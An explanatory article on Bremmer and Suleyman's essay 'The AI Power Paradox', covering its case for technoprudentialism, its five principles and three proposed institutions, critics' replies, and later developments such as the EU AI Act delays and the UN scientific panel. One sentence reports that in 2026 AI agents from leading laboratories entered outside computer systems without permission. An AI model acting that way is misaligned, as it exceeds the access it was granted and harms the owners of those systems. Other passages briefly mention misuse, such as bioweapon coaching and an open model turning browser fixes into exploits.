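# "The AI Power Paradox" by Ian Bremmer and Mustafa Suleyman: the argument, its critics and what followed

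## 2021 to August 2023: the argument that AI is outrunning governments

*The AI Power Paradox* is an essay on the governance of artificial intelligence by the political scientist Ian Bremmer and the AI entrepreneur Mustafa Suleyman. *Foreign Affairs*, an American journal of international relations, published it online on 16 August 2023 and in print in its September/October issue. Bremmer and Suleyman argue that states can still learn to govern AI if they act soon and involve the companies that build it, and they propose five principles and three international institutions to help them do so. The paradox of the title is that AI creates policy problems and, because it changes so fast, also makes them increasingly hard to solve.

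Bremmer was the founder and head of Eurasia Group, a political risk consultancy, and GZERO Media, which publishes commentary on world affairs. Suleyman had co-founded the AI laboratory DeepMind, later left it and its owner, Google, and in 2022 co-founded Inflection AI, which made the chatbot Pi. According to Future Timeline, Inflection had also built a supercomputer with 22,000 Nvidia H100 chips, one of the largest in the industry. Suleyman therefore ran the kind of company that the essay argues should take part in governing AI. He and Bremmer disclose this when they welcome the voluntary safety pledges that Inflection and six other developers made in July 2023.

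### The technopolar idea

Bremmer made half of the argument before ChatGPT existed, in "The Technopolar Moment", published in October 2021, also in *Foreign Affairs*. "Technopolar", modelled on "unipolar" and "bipolar", describes a world in which large technology companies rival states as geopolitical actors. Corporations had influenced governments before, but Bremmer wrote in *Is it time to bow before our tech overlords?* that the East India Company and Exxon worked in physical space and through governments, whereas the technology companies created digital space and set its rules. In a passage that Democracy Digest reprinted in *A ‘Technopolar Moment’?*, he adds that these firms increasingly supply the full range of products a modern society depends on, from payments to logistics.

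Bremmer's argument relied heavily on two events. After the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, Facebook and Twitter suspended President Trump, and Amazon, Apple and Google cut off Parler, a social network that the rioters had used. Bremmer says Congress and the courts did nothing. He also credits Microsoft, not the National Security Agency, with finding the Russian hackers who broke into American agencies and companies in the SolarWinds attack.

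Bremmer sorted the companies into three types by their attitude to the state, and gave examples in a video commentary, *Big Tech's big challenge to the global order* (2021). Globalists want governments to leave them alone so they can sell everywhere; Apple and Tencent come close. National champions align themselves with a home government, as Huawei does and as Microsoft does to a lesser degree. Techno-utopians expect the state to fade away. His examples were Vitalik Buterin of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, some of Elon Musk's plans for space and some of Mark Zuckerberg's for the metaverse. The categories are loose, and *Treating tech giants as nation-states* (2021), an Axios news report on the same essay, lists Microsoft beside Apple among the global players. Bremmer thought the future depended on which type won. If the national champions did, for instance, he expected a technological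 cold war between the United States and China, with little room for Europe.

In 2021 Bremmer granted that states "do have levers", because servers, data centres, money and staff all sit on some state's territory and under its laws. He also accepted that the rise of Big Tech was partly the states' own choice. These concessions get much less room in the 2023 essay, though Bremmer returned to the relation between companies and states in a follow-up on what GZERO Media calls the "fusion" of the two powers.

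By the summer of 2023 governments were working on AI policy. The G7 had launched the "Hiroshima AI process" in May to harmonise its members' rules, the European Parliament had passed a draft of the EU's AI Act in June, and the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had called for a global watchdog in July. Britain preferred a voluntary approach. The United States had restricted exports of advanced chips to China but had no general AI law, and Senator Ted Cruz said that Congress "doesn't know what the hell it's doing". Bremmer and Suleyman welcomed these efforts but considered them inadequate. They objected that the AI Act would not apply in full until 2026, that the British plan had no means of enforcement, and that neither was global.

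### The argument in seven steps

1. AI improves at unusual speed and may come to improve itself. OpenAI's GPT-1 had 117 million parameters (the numbers a model adjusts in training) in 2018; five years later outsiders credited GPT-4 with more than a trillion. Bremmer and Suleyman say that training compute, the amount of calculation that goes into making a model, had grown tenfold every year for ten years. Each jump in scale brought abilities that few people had predicted, and the authors expect developers to succeed soon in building systems that improve themselves.

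2. It spreads cheaply. Meta's Llama-1 leaked onto the internet in early March 2023, about a week after its release. Three years after GPT-3, open-source teams had matched it with models less than one-sixtieth of its size. Since a single "breakout" model could do damage everywhere, the authors see little use in regulating AI in some countries and not in others.

3. Almost all of it is dual-use, meaning that it has both civilian and military applications. Software that drives a car can drive a tank, and a system for diagnosing diseases might be able to create one.

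4. Its harms have no obvious cap and no clear timetable. The list runs from misinformation and surveillance through mass unemployment and accidental war to a general AI beyond human control, which the authors call speculative. In his companion article for GZERO Media, *Can we govern AI before it’s too late?*, Bremmer names human misuse as the catastrophe he really fears. Suleyman, in the PBS interview *Ian Bremmer and Mustafa Suleyman on the Race to Regulate AI* (2023), described seeing tests in which people used language models as coaches for developing bioweapons.

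5. The United States and China see a zero-sum race. Each fears the other's lead more than it fears the technology, so each spends heavily and tries to deny the other what it needs for the next breakthrough.

6. Outside China, private firms control AI. A handful of companies decide what models can do and who may use them, and they alone understand most of what they are making. China may be an exception, because it has integrated its technology companies into the state.

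7. Rules that states make by themselves will therefore fail, and companies must take part in making them.

Only some of these premises support the paradox. Speed and cheap copying make the problem harder as time passes. So does a feedback loop that Bremmer and Suleyman mention only briefly, in which AI could weaken democracy in some countries and with it their ability to pass laws. Dual use and potentially unlimited harm raise the stakes but don't make regulation harder each year. The demand that companies have a seat in governing AI rests almost wholly on private control. When Walter Isaacson asked on PBS what the title meant, Bremmer talked about control, not speed. He said the largest geopolitical change of his lifetime was taking place outside government. The claims about speed and control are separate, because AI could outrun legislatures even if state laboratories built all of it, and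 a private monopoly could control a technology that hardly changed.

Bremmer and Suleyman were also less settled than the essay suggests on what companies' participation would mean. In the essay, they want companies to be "signatories to any agreements on AI", with states keeping a final veto over policy. On PBS, Bremmer called for a "hybrid model" and then said he did not know whether that meant signing treaties. In a video of 17 August 2023, also called *The AI power paradox*, he said companies would not get equal votes.

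### Why neither a pause nor a nuclear treaty

Some industry leaders had called for a pause in AI development to assess the risks. Bremmer and Suleyman argue that the governments that matter would never agree to one, not that it would do harm. In Washington and Beijing, a pause would look like unilateral disarmament. They add that governments may be unable to slow AI down even if they want to, since private companies do the work. These two points are in some tension, because governments drive the race in one paragraph and stand outside it in the next. The points are easier to reconcile if a state can speed up AI development with money and chips but cannot stop it, though Bremmer and Suleyman do not say so.

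Bremmer and Suleyman reject the nuclear comparison because AI systems are far easier to develop, steal and copy than bombs, and because companies hold them instead of governments. On PBS, Bremmer said that the bomb needed rare material and much expertise, so only governments could get one, and that the two superpowers were willing to talk despite hating each other. AI, he said, could reach anyone with a decent computer. Export controls on chips may keep a rival from training the best models, but they do little to stop a trained model from spreading, because it needs far fewer chips to run.

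The rejection is only partial, because one of Bremmer and Suleyman's three institutions would apply the monitoring and verification used in arms control treaties to advanced chips and data centres. By their own reasoning, such inspection can work only before a model has escaped.

### The figures against later data

Tenfold growth for ten years multiplies compute by ten billion, which is near enough to the "five billion times" that Bremmer and Suleyman give for the decade. The two numbers fit each other, but they do not fit the measurements. The research group Epoch AI, in *Trends in AI* (2026), puts growth in training compute for frontier language models at fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of four to six. Compounding makes the difference enormous:

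| Growth per year | Growth over ten years |
| --- | --- |
| 4× | about 1 million |
| 5× (Epoch AI) | about 10 million |
| 6× | about 60 million |
| 10× (Bremmer and Suleyman) | 10 billion |

Epoch AI's series starts in 2020, but the essay's decade starts around 2013, so the earlier years need a separate check. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that one of the largest models of 2020 had used 600,000 times the compute of a landmark 2012 model, which is growth of about 5.3-fold a year. Three more years of fivefold growth would bring the total increase to about 75 million-fold by 2023, less than a sixtieth of the essay's five billion. Bremmer and Suleyman give no source for their figure. Counting from a small experimental model, rather than the largest of its day, could produce it.

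Training compute also grew by less than tenfold a year afterwards. Epoch AI's table of models lists 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations for training GPT-4, released in March 2023, and a speculative estimate of 5 × 10²⁶ for xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025. That is a 24-fold increase in 28 months, or about fourfold a year. At tenfold a year, the increase would have been about 200-fold.

The premise holds despite the correction, because compute still grows by a factor of ten million in a decade at Epoch AI's rate. Moore's Law, the essay's yardstick, doubles computing power every two years, which yields a factor of 32 over the same period. Suleyman, now at Microsoft, still treats the growth of compute as the "core fact" from which everything else in AI follows in *The Exponential Compute Ramp*. *The AI Power Paradox* also forecast models with tens of trillions of parameters within a couple of years and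 more than 100 trillion within five. Outsiders cannot easily check this because leading developers rarely publish parameter counts.

Bremmer and Suleyman erred in the other direction on the spread of models, which has been faster than they predicted. They expected open versions of frontier models to appear two or three years after the leading laboratories developed them. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, had trailed the best closed ones by four months on average since January. The lag is longer for some abilities, such as cyber skills. Epoch AI's page *Open-weight models* put that lag at six to seven months in October 2026, and the British government's AI Security Institute had estimated four to seven, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). Public benchmarks may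 somewhat overstate how well open models perform. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compared 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on public ones and eight to ten months on those with private data, which is still less than half the lag the essay predicted.

Real cases now fit the description of AI as cheap, dual-use and widely available. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update. Each attack cost roughly $1,000.

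The EU has been slower than Bremmer and Suleyman predicted. The AI Act entered into force in August 2024. ComplexDiscovery reported that its general application date of 2 August 2026 did not change, and neither did the start of the EU AI Office's full enforcement role. But an amending law postponed the central rules on high-risk systems. The EU published that law on 24 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. The rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and biometrics, and from 2 August 2028 to AI inside regulated products, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

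The delay supports the claim that governments are slow more than the claim that AI makes them so. The official reason was that the standards and support measures companies need in order to comply were not ready, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*. That is an administrative failure that might also have delayed rules for a slower technology. The EU can legislate on AI within a year, since the amendment, which was largely meant to give companies more time, went from proposal to law in about eight months. It also banned AI systems that make intimate images of people without their consent or depict child sexual abuse. Those bans have applied since 2 December 2026, according to the timetable of the Slovenian regulator AKOS.

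### Whether "either way" holds

Bremmer and Suleyman say that the few leading firms may keep their advantage, or that many smaller players may eclipse them as open models spread without control. They write, "Either way, the AI revolution will take place outside government." This is the weakest part of the argument, because they propose a single remedy for both futures, even though its success depends on whether a few firms or many players have the technology.

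If the few leading firms keep their lead, giving them a seat is useful, since they have the knowledge and their signatures would bind the people who build the dangerous systems. But governments would also have the most power over them in that case, because frontier training needs vast installations at known addresses. The largest known AI data centre, by Epoch AI's count, is in Memphis, Tennessee, and has the capacity of 1.5 million H100 chips. Bremmer's 2021 remark about servers and territory applies fully to it. Governments' lack of expertise is a good reason to consult companies or hire people away from them, but it does not show that rules need the companies' consent. Bremmer and Suleyman concede that the EU did regulate online platforms once it had the political will, though only after a decade or more.

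If smaller players win, a promise by Google or OpenAI will not bind a stranger who has downloaded someone else's model and removed its safeguards. Safety will become a weakest-link problem, in which everyone depends on the least careful participant, and that is unlikely to be one of the large firms at the table. There is some support for this scenario, since Epoch AI estimates that the five best-resourced frontier developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

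Bremmer and Suleyman partly answer this objection by proposing that scientists, trade unions and civil society take part alongside Big Tech, and that an international body be able to have a dangerous model taken down. But scattered users have no representative who could take part. A takedown order also relies on state power, which Bremmer and Suleyman had called inadequate, and it comes late, since the AI Security Institute describes the misuse risk from releasing a dangerous open-weight model as persistent and irreversible. Bremmer argued on PBS that as models reach individuals, the United States and China will both want to protect the authority of the state and will have reason to work together. That may be right, but it supports a deal between governments, with companies in a secondary role.

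The large firms can still provide a warning, because they usually reach a dangerous capability first. The institute describes the time before open models catch up as preparation time for defenders. Two or three years would have been comfortable for repairing software or screening orders for dangerous biological material, but the gap is only four to seven months.

Events have also produced a situation that fits neither of the futures the essay describes. The strongest open-weight models in Epoch AI's table come from a few identifiable Chinese companies, including Moonshot, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba, a group small enough to invite to a summit. Bremmer and Suleyman thought China was the one country where the state might keep control of its AI firms. If they were right, China's signature on an agreement would do more than any other to slow the spread of open models.

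## August to December 2023: five principles, three institutions and the first replies

Bremmer and Suleyman took their remedy from finance. Under what they call "technoprudentialism", global institutions would find and reduce the risks AI poses to world stability without choking off innovation. The models for this are the International Monetary Fund (IMF), the Bank for International Settlements and, above all, the Financial Stability Board (FSB). The word echoes "macroprudential", which describes financial policy that protects the whole system and not just one bank.

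### What the financial model supports

G20 leaders created the FSB in April 2009, during a financial crisis. It brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators from the G20 countries and a few other financial centres, along with international bodies such as the IMF. The FSB says it first looks for weaknesses in the financial system, then coordinates policies to deal with them, and finally monitors whether its members carry those policies out.

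The Financial Stability Board (FSB) is not based on a treaty, and its policies do not legally bind its members. Under the *Charter of the Financial Stability Board* (2012), members decide by consensus and submit to peer reviews. The FSB's articles of association (2013) let members recuse themselves at any time from work that conflicts with their own laws or policies. Brookings (2016), the American think tank, calls the FSB a "trans-network" whose members do most of the work of implementing its policies. That can work because the members are represented by central bank governors, heads of regulators and deputy finance ministers, who can apply at home what they have agreed.

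Article 5 of the board's charter restricts membership to public authorities and international bodies, so no commercial bank is a member. Article 10 lets the chair invite private-sector representatives to particular sessions. Bremmer and Suleyman compare the big technology companies to systemically important banks, whose failure would endanger the rest. In finance, that label subjects a bank to stricter rules but does not give it a seat on the board. The comparison therefore supports an international body that closely monitors a few large AI companies, but it does not support making those companies signatories.

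Another difference is that banks needed licences long before 2009, and national supervisors could inspect them and shut them down. The FSB coordinates powers its members already have. In 2023 nobody needed a licence to train a frontier model, so an AI counterpart would have had little to coordinate. Bremmer and Suleyman mention licensing only near the end of the essay, in a list of other measures governments will need, although, judging by the financial precedent, it should come first.

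*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) attempts to work out the analogy with finance in detail, much of which the essay left open. It distinguishes rules that strengthen a single institution from rules against weaknesses that many institutions share. In AI, a shared weakness might be a trick that gets round the safeguards at several laboratories because their systems have a similar design. Mehta would estimate each model's danger by multiplying its training compute by two scores between 0 and 1, for its autonomy and its reach. Requirements would tighten whenever the total across the leading laboratories rose quickly, much as bank regulators tighten capital requirements in a credit boom. Bremmer and Suleyman borrow the institutions of finance but not these methods, and the danger they stress most, a single "breakout" model, could arise even if every other developer behaved well.

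Mehta also lists ways the analogy fails. An AI laboratory has no balance sheet of capabilities for an auditor to check, and no market price rises when it takes more risk. AI changes over weeks or months, while credit changes over years. Most seriously, a central bank can inject large amounts of money into a failing system, but there is no comparable remedy for a dangerous model that has already spread. Mehta concedes that ratios and tiers borrowed from banking could give false assurance.

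### "Above" geopolitics

Eurasia Group, Bremmer's consultancy, made a bolder claim for the model than the essay does. Its *Technoprudentialism* (2023) argues that macroprudential bodies work "largely above normal politics and geopolitics" because everyone recognises financial stability as such an important public good, and that AI governance would work the same way. GZERO Media's *Can the world learn how to govern artificial intelligence* supports this by noting that the United States, China and Europe cooperate in these institutions despite their conflicts.

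They do cooperate, and Russia is also a member of the FSB. But the FSB allots seats partly by the size of each economy, gives every member a say through consensus and lets members step out when they disagree. These rules accommodate geopolitics, and rivals can sit together partly because the FSB requires little of them.

The incentives also differ. A banking collapse in one large economy hurts the others, so each has a selfish reason to help prevent it, whereas Bremmer and Suleyman themselves say that Washington and Beijing see AI as a race with one winner. Suleyman put it more strongly in late September 2023, at an event in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Series on Emerging Technology, U.S. Foreign Policy, and World Order*, where he called American chip controls "frankly, a declaration of economic war". He also thought they gave the United States good leverage to bring China into negotiations.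 A body that starts from that kind of pressure could still be useful, but it wouldn't be independent of geopolitics.

The FSB is also an awkward precedent because governments built it after a crash. Bremmer told PBS that it would probably take "a few slaps in the face" before the United States and China worked together on AI, and that he and Suleyman wrote the essay to get leaders thinking before that happened.

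### The five principles

Bremmer and Suleyman call for AI governance to be precautionary, agile, inclusive, impermeable and targeted. Each principle makes sense alone, but most of the difficulty comes from trying to follow all five at once.

Precaution means preventing harm instead of cleaning up afterwards. Bremmer and Suleyman justify it by arguing that too little restraint could cause an irreversible catastrophe, which they consider worse than losing the large benefits that too much would forgo. They therefore want developers and owners to prove that a system is safe "above some reasonable threshold", but do not say where the threshold lies or what would count as proof. Helen Toner of CSET told the Council on Foreign Relations that the methods engineers use to verify an autopilot do not work on deep learning, the technique behind large language models. If she is right, a strict burden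 of proof would keep new models off the market, which comes close to the pause that the essay dismisses as unattainable, while a loose one would be a formality. At the same event, Suleyman leaned towards strictness, suggesting that developers might have to offer "provable safety" and that the next five years should go a little slower than earlier waves of technology, though he said the idea was tentative.

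Meeting the burden of proof also costs money, which large companies have more of. The One World Trust is a British charity that works on global governance, and its *Beyond the Paradox* backed the burden of proof "even if this raises entry barriers favouring Big Tech". Mehta would address this by scaling the requirements to a developer's capabilities and footprint. That would spare most start-ups, but it would also put less scrutiny on small open projects, which the essay treats as a main route by which dangerous models spread.

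In his video of 17 August, Bremmer said the principle of "do no harm" applied to regulators too, because badly designed institutions could be dangerous and cut off innovation. That reading might make a regulator hesitate to act at all, whereas the essay's version would lead a regulator to hold back a doubtful model.

Agility is the least controversial of the five principles. Public institutions tend to become rigid, and Bremmer and Suleyman want rules that change as AI does. The One World Trust agreed and added that the institutions should revise their own principles from time to time. The FSB is fairly agile because its decisions bind no one. A treaty with many parties and serious consequences for leaving would be much harder to amend.

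The principle of inclusion departs furthest from ordinary diplomacy, since it would make companies parties to summits and agreements, though states would keep a final veto. Bremmer and Suleyman would include companies because governments neither understand nor control AI, and because regulators in earlier waves of technology gave companies so much freedom that the companies overstepped and provoked a harsh reaction. They argue that involving developers from the start would reduce the need for "costly and adversarial regulation" later.

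The obvious danger is regulatory capture, in which an industry bends the rules meant to control it. Bremmer and Suleyman say that governments must guard against it, but the only safeguard they propose is the veto, which is a poor defence because capture works on the officials who hold it. Mehta suggests more practical measures, including waiting periods before officials can join laboratories, disclosure of private meetings and enough in-house expertise for regulators to check what companies tell them. That expertise would also weaken the case for companies as signatories, because regulators' lack of it is supposed to make the companies indispensable.

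As the head of Inflection AI, Suleyman stood to gain both a say in the rules and gentler rules. But not everything he said served his company. At the Council he praised the EU's AI Act and wanted developers to carry more of the burden. Still, the argument that companies must help write the rules needs more support than the word of someone who runs one. Raffi Krikorian, who interviewed Bremmer for the Emerson Collective podcast *Ian Bremmer's plan for global AI governance* (2023), raised both regulatory capture and whether companies should help regulate themselves. A few weeks later Bremmer told the Council that he was "not super comfortable" with the hybrid model and would not choose it if there were ten years to get governance right. That makes the model an emergency measure, but the essay doesn't set an end date for it, as such measures usually do.

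In *Fostering More Inclusive Democracy with AI* (2023), an article in the IMF's magazine F&D, the political scientist Hélène Landemore argues that AI governance needs ordinary citizens as well as experts, because it involves choices such as how to share the economic gains and losses. By 2020 the OECD had counted close to 600 cases in which a random sample of citizens studied an issue and made recommendations. Landemore thinks AI could let such assemblies grow by translating between languages and summarising what thousands of people have said. In December 2022 Meta held a discussion of online bullying with 6,000 users from 32 countries, in which a simple AI system allotted speaking time.

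Bremmer and Suleyman would include trade unions and civil society groups, but they justify inclusion mostly by who has knowledge and control, whereas Landemore justifies it by who has to live with the result. Landemore's argument better answers the essay's admission that technology companies may lack democratic legitimacy. It is less clear that Landemore's approach would change decisions, since Landemore grants that politicians have easily ignored such consultations. Companies are also still involved. Meta ran the discussion of online bullying, and Landemore discloses a role advising an OpenAI grant programme for democratic tools.

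### How watertight is watertight?

By "impermeable" Bremmer and Suleyman mean a system of rules that covers every country and the whole supply chain, from chips to users, and that is easy to join and hard to leave. Eurasia Group's *5 Principles for AI Governance* (2023) puts this more bluntly: "There can be no gaps." Bremmer and Suleyman say AI safety is a weakest-link problem, and the weak link may be a country, a company or a technology. Climate policy differs because it depends on the sum of everyone's efforts, so a country that cheats removes only its own contribution.

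A hypothetical example shows how demanding this is. If 100 developers each comply with probability 0.99, independently of one another, then on average 99 comply. That would be a very good result in climate policy, but the probability that all 100 comply is only 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. To raise it to 0.9, each developer would have to comply with a probability of about 0.999.

The example assumes that developers fail independently and that a single failure is enough for disaster. Shared inspectors could make failures less independent, and most lapses would do limited damage. If a single failure were always enough, a crisis body would have little point, yet Bremmer and Suleyman propose one. They seem to expect some leaks, which is sensible, so "impermeable" describes an aim, and governance that falls short of it can still be worth having.

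The state's veto is a bigger problem. It could let a government exempt itself from a rule, which would leave a gap in the rule's coverage, or it could block the rule for everybody. Perhaps Bremmer and Suleyman mean only that companies may never outvote states, which would be harmless, but they would still have to explain what happens when two states disagree. The FSB settles such disagreements by letting members step aside.

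The principle may also direct attention to the wrong places. In 2026 the AI agents that entered outside computer systems without permission came from leading laboratories rather than badly governed countries.

The last principle, targeting, means matching the tool to the risk. Disinformation and a runaway general AI need different measures. Some measures should apply where companies collect data and others where they sell chips, and voluntary guidance may be enough for one problem while another needs strict enforcement. Bremmer and Suleyman want a constantly updated classification of AI's effects to guide the choice, and they want regulators to have direct access to important models. Targeting is compatible with impermeability if someone is responsible for the risks that no tool covers.

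Suleyman's remarks at the Council fit less well with the essay's call for "starting from scratch". Toner argued there that existing agencies should come first, with aviation regulators responsible for AI in aircraft and drug regulators for AI in medicine, and that no single bill or agency could deal with everything. Suleyman replied, "Strongly agree." He had already told the audience that existing regimes could achieve a lot, and that the real gap was in systems that improve their own code or act autonomously. This programme is narrower and more practical than the essay's.

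### The three institutions

| Institution | Mandate | Model | Members | Powers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Intergovernmental Panel on Artificial Intelligence | Assess the state of AI, its risks and possible policies | The UN's climate panel, the IPCC | Scientists; Bremmer also spoke of governments and business leaders | Regular reports; in Suleyman's version, audits of laboratories |
| Arms control regime | Contain the race and stop dangerous systems from spreading | Cold War arms control | The United States, China and their largest technology companies | Monitoring of advanced chips and data centres |
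| Geotechnology Stability Board | Prevent AI crises and respond to them | The FSB | Public authorities, with companies as partners or members | Coordination of responses; removal of dangerous open models |

The essay leaves out the panel's name and the companies' place in the arms control regime, which come from Eurasia Group's *3 Governance Regimes for AI* (2023).

The panel looks like the easiest of the three institutions to set up, because it would only advise. But Suleyman wanted it to do more, and on PBS he described a body with access to all the largest laboratories that could probe their models, examine their training data and tell competitors about the weaknesses it found. The IPCC, by contrast, reviews published research. Leading AI companies publish only part of theirs, so there is a good case for the stronger version. However, a panel that depends on companies for access and includes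 their leaders would struggle to stay as independent as the essay demands. The One World Trust liked the idea and pointed out that the panel would have to report more often than the IPCC.

For the arms control regime, Bremmer and Suleyman suggest guardrails "proposed and policed by a third party", but don't say who that might be. They also suggest joint American and Chinese efforts against proliferation, including "interventionist cybertools", presumably hacking. The One World Trust called this part of the plan "somewhat nebulous" and wanted it to involve more countries, including Russia. Bremmer wanted governments and companies to have the plan ready when a crisis came, and did not claim that anyone could carry it out in 2023.

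Of the three proposed institutions, the Geotechnology Stability Board would have the most power and is the least clearly defined. The essay describes it as a "technocratic" body that engages with the private sector, while Bremmer's video describes it as a group of "national and technology actors". The difference matters because the board must be able to take down an extremely dangerous model that somebody uploads, or direct national authorities to do so. Bremmer and Suleyman accept that this involves some online censorship. Despite the similar name, the board would be a new kind of international authority, because the Financial Stability Board cannot direct national authorities to do anything.

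Such an authority needs a definition of "extremely dangerous", a standard of evidence and an appeals process, and the essay includes none of these. If companies sat on the board, those that sell access to closed models could vote to remove free competitors. States could also abuse the authority. Mehta warns that a government body with wide powers over AI might use safety reporting to spy on companies or punish firms that are out of political favour, and recommends judicial review and laws that expire unless legislators renew them. Those safeguards would suit the Geotechnology Stability Board too, although no court or legislature has the worldwide jurisdiction needed to oversee its takedown orders.

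### Two replies

Marc Rotenberg of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an American research and advocacy group, challenged Bremmer and Suleyman in person at the Council's event and announced a letter in the next issue of *Foreign Affairs*. He objected that the essay gave too little credit to almost a decade of work on AI governance in the G7, the G20 and the OECD. Suleyman joked that his co-author was terrible at research. Bremmer replied that he knew of this work, but that national leaders had not treated it as a priority, whereas AI now came up in every conversation he had with them.

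That is a fair account of what had changed in politics. It does not fully answer the objection, because earlier principles can be useful even if presidents ignored them, and they make it harder to justify a fresh start. The One World Trust's comparison offers the essay some support. The Trust found that major sets of principles, such as the OECD's and UNESCO's, often leave out precaution, and that "impermeable" was uncommon in the literature.

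Rotenberg also asked that safety not displace fairness at the AI summit Britain was about to hold. The same concern applies to technoprudentialism. Bremmer and Suleyman list discrimination among AI's harms, but a mandate to protect geopolitical stability would hardly cover a biased hiring system, which can treat many people unfairly without destabilising anything.

The One World Trust was friendlier. It embraced all five principles and thought the three institutions deserved serious consideration, but it objected that no umbrella convention tied them together, even though Bremmer and Suleyman insist on governance without gaps. It suggested the UN conventions on the law of the sea and on climate change as models. It also noted that many treaties are weakly enforced, and asked for a detailed plan to protect the new bodies from both governments and companies. These criticisms are sound, but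 the Trust's own remedies are less convincing. A convention would take years to negotiate, which conflicts with the principle of agility, and the Trust admits that the world federal government it wants people to explore is a distant prospect.

### The shorter version for the IMF

Bremmer and Suleyman restated their case in December 2023 in *Building Blocks for AI Governance*, which ran in F&D directly before Landemore's article. They repeated the paradox, the tenfold annual growth in compute and all five principles. They also again proposed making companies parties to international agreements, though they conceded that this "may veer toward unprecedented".

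The article does not propose the three institutions, though it mentions that Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, had called for a body like the IPCC. It also omits the developer's burden of proof, the states' final veto and the warning about capture. The word "technoprudentialism" does not appear either, although the article ran in the magazine of one of the institutions that inspired the term. GZERO Media had predicted that the term "will almost certainly come to define the way AI is governed".

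The article is only about two pages long, so the omissions need not mean that Bremmer and Suleyman had changed their minds, but they do alter the balance of the argument. In August the demand for company participation came with limits. In December it appears with almost none, supported by the claim that the best industry regulation "has always worked collaboratively with the commercial sector". Bremmer and Suleyman now say that agreement on principles must come before good institutions. They still want penalties for leaving the regime, and still do not say who would impose them on a country like the United States or China.

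## Late 2023 to 2026: what became of the three proposed institutions

By December 2026, one of the three proposed institutions had a close counterpart, a scientific panel at the United Nations. The United States and China had agreed to discuss AI and to open a channel for incidents, but had announced no limits on what either may build. The Geotechnology Stability Board appears not to have been created.

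| Proposal of 2023 | Nearest counterpart in December 2026 | Who takes part | What the counterpart lacks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scientific panel | Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | 40 experts, in a personal capacity | Access to laboratories; any remit over military AI |
| Arms control regime | US-Chinese AI dialogue and incident channel | The two governments | Limits, inspection, companies as parties |
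| Geotechnology Stability Board | None | Nobody | Everything, including the power to remove models |

There is no evidence that the essay caused the first two. Guterres had called for a global watchdog a month before the essay appeared, and an IPCC for AI was a common idea. In *Architecture Without an Architect?*, Chesterman (2026) lists the IPCC among academics' favourite models, along with the UN's nuclear agency and the physics laboratory CERN.

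### Bremmer at the United Nations

Bremmer joined the UN's High-level Advisory Body on AI, a group of 38 people from government, business, universities and civil society, and sat on its executive committee. The committee's other members were Carme Artigas, who had run Spain's digital policy; James Manyika of Google; and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. When the body released its interim report in December 2023, the four presented it in an article, *What Global AI Governance Must Do*.

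Bremmer and colleagues started from a diagnosis much like the essay's, that a handful of chief executives and market actors in a few countries drive AI. Bremmer and Suleyman had concluded that those companies must sign the agreements, whereas Bremmer and colleagues concluded that most of the world, especially the Global South, had no voice, and that only the UN had the legitimacy to give it one. Their five principles are solutions that fit local contexts, governance in the public interest, harmonised regional rules, protection of privacy and personal agency, and a basis in the UN Charter and human rights law, which leaves out the essay's principles of precaution and impermeability.

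The financial analogy remains in only one sentence, in which the four wrote that the world would need to monitor and respond to destabilising incidents, "as major central banks do in the face of financial crises", and perhaps to enforce rules. They did not say which body would do this. Bremmer was speaking for a committee, and in the same month he and Suleyman were still asking in the IMF's magazine for companies to become parties to agreements, so the article should not be read as a change of mind.

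The advisory body published its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, in September 2024. It recommended a scientific panel, a regular policy dialogue, an exchange for technical standards, help for poorer countries and a small AI office in the UN Secretariat. It did not recommend an international AI agency, but did not rule one out if the risks grew. The body also found that only the G7 countries belonged to all seven of the main international AI initiatives, and that about a hundred states belonged to none. Chesterman, then the body's principal researcher, writes that governments at that month's UN summit had "no appetite and even less money" for ambitious institutions. They agreed to the panel and the dialogue, which were the two cheapest proposals.

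### A panel without the keys to the laboratory

The UN General Assembly established the panel on 26 August 2025, when it adopted the resolution *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* without a vote. The secretary-general recommends 40 experts and the Assembly appoints them for three years. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, and all must disclose conflicts of interest. One co-chair comes from a developed country and the other from a developing one. The first co-chairs are the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa.

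The panel must produce a "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report each year, and it may add briefs on particular topics. Its job is to synthesise existing research, which makes it much more like the IPCC than like the laboratory inspectorate Suleyman had wanted. The resolution does not require companies to disclose anything to the panel.

The UN panel is freer than the IPCC in that it publishes without government approval. Governments approve the IPCC's summaries for policymakers, and its assessments take six or seven years. Tony Oweke negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, he writes that developing countries wanted governments to have some say in the panel's administration and more in choosing its experts, but richer countries refused any channel for government influence.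 He worries that governments may ignore findings they had no part in. He also notes that the short briefs get less scientific scrutiny than the annual report.

Nearly everyone in those negotiations wanted to keep the big technology companies at a distance, contrary to the essay's principle of inclusion. They only partly succeeded. By Oweke's count, four of the panel's 40 members work mainly for large American technology firms. Governments were also reluctant to let the UN's technology office run the secretariat, but that office now coordinates it, with staff from two other UN agencies. The panel says the secretariat does not direct its scientific work.

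The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI released its first output, the *Preliminary Report*, on 1 July 2026. Its main warning is that safeguards cannot keep pace with what AI can do. The panel adds that policymakers need evidence before they act, but that by the time the evidence is clear it may be too late. In a statement quoted in Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), Bengio said more broadly that AI was outpacing "both scientific understanding and governments' ability to adapt". The warning is close to the AI power paradox, and it now comes from a body that the General Assembly appointed. Chesterman traces the problem to David Collingridge, who argued in 1980 that regulators know little at the early stage, when acting is easy, and that by the time they know more, change is harder.

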